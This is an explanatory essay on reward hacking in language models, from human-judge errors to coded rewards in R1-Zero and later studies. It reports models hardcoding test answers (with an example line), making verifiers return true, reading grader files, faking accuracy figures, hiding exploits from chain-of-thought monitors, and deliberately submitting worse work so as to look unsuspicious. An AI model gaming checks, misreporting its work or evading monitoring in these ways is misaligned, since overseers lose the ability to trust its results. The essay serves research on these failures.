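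What the objection leaves out is that the error lies in somebody's belief. The Lego designers could compare their rule with a video of the flipped brick and see that something was wrong. A labeller who believes a falsehood sees nothing wrong with an answer that repeats it, and a developer who shares the belief will not catch it either. The answer can also change what the judge believes. An invented statistic may turn a doubtful judge into a confident one, whereas no comment in a program will persuade a test suite to pass it. (An AI judge that reads the comment may be less reliable in this respect.)

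The experiment with misconceptions suggests that such errors also become more common as tasks get harder for the judge. The difference from hand-coded rewards is partly one of degree, since a fixed test suite may also miss more faults in a complicated program. But a person can misjudge even a one-line answer if they lack the knowledge to check it.

The difference matters most for the remedy, because people, unlike a distance formula, often judge better with more time or information. OpenAI improved the reward for grasping by adding the white lines to the scene, without changing the labellers' instructions or the fitting method. In the question task used by Wen and colleagues, groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers. Other proposed aids include AI systems that criticise an answer or debate it in front of the judge, but Wen and colleagues note that few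 researchers have tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors.

Developers can also correct the reward without changing the judge. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making the policy agree more often. In the example of the myth, subtracting 0.4 from the reward for every agreeing answer would keep the policy's rate of agreement at its starting 50 per cent. But the penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so someone must first identify the false beliefs. The developer also needs a program to detect agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's errors.

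Forecasters could have predicted only part of this failure from the hand-coded cases, that training will find whatever bad work people approve of. To predict that people would approve of bad work, they also had to assume that judges have limited time and knowledge and tend to like agreement. The 2016 example of an office robot that hides its mess rests on such an assumption, as does the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2021 suggestion that training on human judgments would produce flawed work that appeals to evaluators. Sharma and colleagues set out to test Cotra's suggestion. Forecasters could not have predicted the size of the effect from this assumption, because the same labellers who favoured agreement also favoured the truth.

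## Language models trained on rewards written in code

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a language model that it had trained by reinforcement learning, using a program instead of a reward model to mark each answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, gives two reasons for this return to hand-coded rewards. DeepSeek had found that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, and retraining one takes extra resources and complicates the whole process. Retraining is the usual remedy for reward hacking, and in the Atari games, fresh labels and a refitted reward model had stopped most of the exploits.

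Rewards written in code suit mathematics and programming because many maths problems have a known answer and programmers can write tests for code. A computer can therefore mark a huge number of attempts without human labellers, who can tire or favour answers that agree with them. Training with such rewards raised R1-Zero's single-attempt success rate on AIME, an American maths competition, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

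Checks written in code are narrow and often ignore how the model reached its answer. Wang and colleagues note that people often assume rewards based on these checks are robust to reward hacking because the checks are objective.

### From a checker to a trained model

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program scores them. In maths, the model has to put its final answer in a specified place, such as inside a box, so the program can find it. R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags.

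The training algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, subject to a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and each gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two pass, each has an advantage of about 1.7, and each failure has about −0.6. If only one passes, its advantage is about 2.6, so a success counts for more when it is rare. If all eight fail, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

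The algorithm has no information about how an answer passed, so on a problem the model can't yet solve, a single answer that passes by a trick gets all of that large positive push.

The boat and the chatbot compared earlier differed both in where the reward came from and in what the policy could do before training. R1-Zero has a hand-coded reward, like the boat, but began as a language model trained on large amounts of text, like the chatbot. Comparing it with a chatbot therefore holds the starting policy roughly fixed while changing the source of the reward, though the tasks, the amount of training and the length of an episode may still differ.

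### A function that knows only the tests

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest prime factor of a number. It can see three tests, which expect 5 for the input 15, 7 for 28 and 97 for 97. A correct program passes them all, and so does this line:

`return {15: 5, 28: 7, 97: 97}.get(n, 0)`

The line looks up the input in a table of the three expected answers and returns 0 for anything else, so for 21 it returns 0 instead of 7. The policy earned the full reward without solving the problem, as the boat did by circling its lagoon. In both cases, the written rule leaves out a condition that its author took for granted.

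The incentives are different, though. Circling earned the boat more points than racing, whereas the table of answers only ties with a correct program. Which of the two training favours depends on how easily the policy comes up with each. Say that the starting model writes a correct program in 10 per cent of its attempts and a table in 5 per cent, and that everything else fails. Under a reward with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. If training continues until nearly every answer passes, about a third of the answers will be tables. Now take a harder problem, where the starting model writes a correct program in only 0.1 per cent of attempts but still writes a table in 5 per cent. The tests are no worse than before, yet tables end up as 98 per cent of the answers. (A real training run may not keep the ratio exactly.)

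The obvious fix is to add tests that the model can't see. The table fails the first hidden test, and no labeller has to judge anything. But unlike the boat, a language model with access to a computer can look for the hidden tests.

### Exploits in training and in evaluations

Language models have done all this in practice. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, includes reasoning that the company's models wrote during training. Rogero (2026) reprints some of these passages in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In one, the model wrote that the tests only called the main function and checked its return value, and decided to report success immediately when the input was empty. In another, it planned to make a verification function always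 return true. These passages show that the behaviour occurred during training and that the model sometimes described it openly, but they don't show how often it occurred.

Developers can use this openness by having another AI system read the reasoning and flag suspect plans. Making those flags part of the reward turns the monitor into another proxy, and Baker and colleagues found that this is risky because the model may keep exploiting the tests but stop writing about it.

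METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in June 2025 on exploits by already trained models, mainly OpenAI's o3. Rogero reproduces results from METR's tests of different instructions for a task about speeding up a script. The model exploited the task in 80 per cent of attempts with the original prompt, 80 per cent when asked not to cheat, 70 per cent when asked not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

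The differences between these figures don't show much. All the figures are multiples of 5, as they would be with 20 attempts per prompt, and in that case 80 and 95 per cent are only three attempts apart. It is clearer that none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour, which makes it hard to argue that the model had simply not been told what the designers wanted. But *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, treats METR's cases as examples from particular tasks and set-ups, not as estimates of how common exploits are among advanced models.

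The same caution applies to the figures for 2026 that Rogero collects. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried an exploit in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model it had evaluated on the same system. One of its methods was to hide code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark. The reviewer judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In August 2026, METR concluded that OpenAI agents that had attacked outside computer systems during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer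 worked.

Nearly all these figures measure behaviour after training, in tests where the model received no reward. They indicate which habits a model shows when a new grader scores its work. Explaining where those habits came from requires comparing models that were trained differently.

### DeepSeek's two models

In the most quoted comparison of this kind, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports exploit rates of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero. Thaman gave 13 models tasks such as searching logs, rebuilding damaged files and training a small predictive model. Each model could run commands in a closed computer environment, and the software logged every file the model read or changed. The instructions did not mention cheating or oversight.

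In one task, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log file, which took about eight steps to do honestly. The model instead took two steps: it listed the contents of the folder, found a file that belonged to the grader, and copied the identifiers from it. In another task, R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a predictive model. It read the checking program, worked out that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

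A run could count as both correct and an exploit, and the identifiers o3 copied were correct. The exploit rate therefore includes some runs that produced the intended output in an unintended way. Whether this is reward hacking depends on whether the goal was to get the list or to have the model do the work of finding it.

V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture, the same pretraining and 671 billion parameters each. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly to imitate example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with programmed rewards. The confidence intervals for their exploit rates, 0.1 to 2.6 per cent for V3 and 10.0 to 18.5 per cent for R1-Zero, do not overlap. These intervals are roughly what 2 and 38 exploits would give if each model had been scored 275 times. The breakdown by type of task looks less reliable. Thaman reports rates between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent for V3 in each of the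 four types, but the paper describes only 60 separately scored steps per type, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7 per cent.

Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining. The gap has at least two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to exploit graders, or training on example answers may have taught V3 not to. Testing the base model DeepSeek built both from would have helped distinguish them, but it was not among the 13 tested.

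Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of openly available models, each made up of a model and a later version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. One of their experiments is much like the prime-factor example. The model gets a programming problem in which one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so a correct program can't pass them all. It has three tries and is allowed to give up. A program that passes every test was almost certainly written to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expects.

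Across eight such settings, the later version in all four pairs exploited the task more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. The increase was 56 per cent from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, a model related to R1-Zero but also trained on example answers. This is much smaller than the 23-fold difference in Thaman's comparison, but the tasks and models differ, so neither number is a general estimate of how much reinforcement learning increases exploitation.

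Part of the increase may also be due to the later versions' greater skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observed that the earlier versions sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to be able to exploit it. Some of the later versions had also trained against reward models, so the increase cannot be attributed to programmed graders alone.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a smaller experiment with more tightly controlled training, followed three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters through two stages. The models first imitated a filtered set of synthetic examples, then went through reinforcement learning on a task whose checker they could override. The researchers tested them on HumanEval, a benchmark of ordinary programming problems, and found that exploits became more common after each stage. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 0.03 after imitation and 0.17 after reinforcement learning.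 In training, the models had overridden the checker, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected results of the visible tests into their code.

This result makes the simple skill explanation less likely, because the model had already seen examples of the task through imitation. It also shows that a model doesn't need to be large or advanced to learn such exploits, though a researcher had to build a task whose checker was easy to override.

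### Habits that spread beyond the tests

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to exploit tests. They used programming tasks like those Anthropic uses to train its own models. According to Rogero's summary, learning the exploits sharply increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. RLHF then removed the behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complicated tasks.

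Nothing like this happened in the early cases, because a policy that learned to circle in CoastRunners had no other behaviour to corrupt. A language model has already learned a great deal about cheating and the sort of person who cheats, and one of Anthropic's remedies suggests that this matters. The researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, and the wider effects shrank, although the reward was the same. Later work found gaps in this remedy, and nobody yet understands well why it works. But if a sentence in the prompt can change what a model learns from a given reward, the reward alone doesn't determine the outcome.

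In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took saved copies of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two versions of each copy by training it further on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a model that read them in a prompt might recognise that it was being tested.

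They then gave each version a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The late copy of o3 broke its promise in 87 per cent of runs when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and in 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early copy, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, though by varying amounts, in 14 programming evaluations where the grader and other authorities differed over matters such as the style of quotation marks.

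Critics objected that the boat was not a preview of an AI system that pursues reward for its own sake. The copies of o3 are better evidence on that question, since their behaviour depended on what they had learned about the grader's preferences. But the experiment doesn't show that they valued reward as an end. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure cannot distinguish this from siding with the grader for some further purpose. The models also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released products.

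Højmark and colleagues summarise related observations from 2026 in Anthropic's reports on its models. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training speculated about what a grader would probably check and shaped their answers to fit. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. These are single observations, reported without rates. For o3, Højmark and colleagues report that the two copies reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts on tests designed to bring out the behaviour.

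### Two ways to read the return of test exploits

The early cases may have been sound evidence about hand-coded rewards all along. Developers stopped hearing about such failures when they trained chatbots on human judgments, and heard about them again when they went back to writing rewards in code. If so, the boat example was much better evidence about R1-Zero than about chatbots.

Language models trained on rewards written in code often exploit them in the same ways earlier programs did. Long before anyone trained a language model on tests, GenProg deleted its answer files and returned an empty list that passed as sorted. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised exploit rates by an average of 301 per cent in their programming settings and 43 per cent in the others, which suggests that models exploit graders most when they resemble the ones used in training.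 Weak graders also contribute. When Thaman protected the grader's files, checked each step and tightened the output format, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent with no significant loss of correct work.

The other reading is that capable and heavily trained policies will exploit any grader, so the source of the reward hardly matters. *AI Finds A Way* leans towards this reading, arguing that large pretrained models have not resolved the early failures and can make them worse. The copies of o3 suggest a mechanism. A policy that has learned to find out what a grader rewards could presumably do so with either a test suite or a reward model. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' 43 per cent also supports this reading. In another of their settings, a customer service job, a model could improve its ratings by sharing the feedback link less often with angry customers.

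Learned rewards still fail too. In April 2026, OpenAI explained why several of its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, and OpenAI had then trained new models on some of the resulting text. This failure was milder than an attack on a test suite, but it occurred in a model at least as advanced as those that attacked their tests.

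Thaman's results count against a strong version of the second reading. On the standard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 88.5 per cent of cases and o3 in 87.9, but their exploit rates were 0 and 11.8 per cent. If capability were enough, two models of such similar ability should not have differed so much. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, to 1.2 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 19.6 for o3. This fits the prime-factor example, in which tables of answers replace correct programs as those programs become hard to write. Other studies disagree about the effect of capability. Rogero cites two in which more capable models generally exploited tests more often, each with one developer's models as an exception, and a third that found the reverse.

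A researcher could separate the readings by changing only the policy or only the reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, came close to changing only the policy. They used a set of small grid games that DeepMind researchers had published in 2017 to test the safety of reinforcement learning agents. They kept the hand-coded rewards and had language models play in text. In one game, a boat is supposed to complete laps but earns reward for moving onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares, collecting the reward from a single arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

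The resemblance to the lagoon is partly superficial. Going back and forth earned GPT-5-mini an average of 9.4 points of visible reward, less than the 24.1 that Qwen earned by completing laps. The prompt also did not explain the goal or the scoring rule. When the researchers told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score for doing the task properly rose from −9.1 to 22.0.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the games' rewards. At every model size, the visible reward rose but the hidden score did not. They suggest that the models already knew a passable way to earn reward and settled on it before they had tried the safe one. That explanation is closer to the case of the robot arm that learned to flip its Lego brick before it had learned to stack, and nearly the opposite of a powerful search uncovering an obscure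 loophole. The experiment shows that a written reward from 2017 can still mislead a pretrained policy, but not whether a learned reward would have misled the same policy less.

To distinguish the two readings, a researcher would have to train two copies of one language model on the same programming problems, with the same number of steps and the same KL penalty. One copy would get its reward from passing visible tests, and the other from a reward model fitted to people's judgments of the programs. The two rewards would have to be about equally accurate on the starting model's programs, since otherwise the experiment would only show that a worse reward gives worse results. The researcher would then run both copies' programs on hidden tests. If the copy trained on visible tests exploited its reward much more than the other, that would favour the first reading, while similar rates would favour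 the second.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment with a model that can act on its environment. The closest is OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, in which quality rose and then fell under both a score written in code and a reward model, as expected under the second reading. But those policies could only write summaries, and had no test files to read or graders to tamper with. The method used by Højmark and colleagues would allow a partial test with fewer resources. Documents could describe the grader as a test suite to one copy of a trained model and as a panel of human raters to another, with the same preferences in both, to see whether the model follows the grader's preferences more readily in one case than the other.
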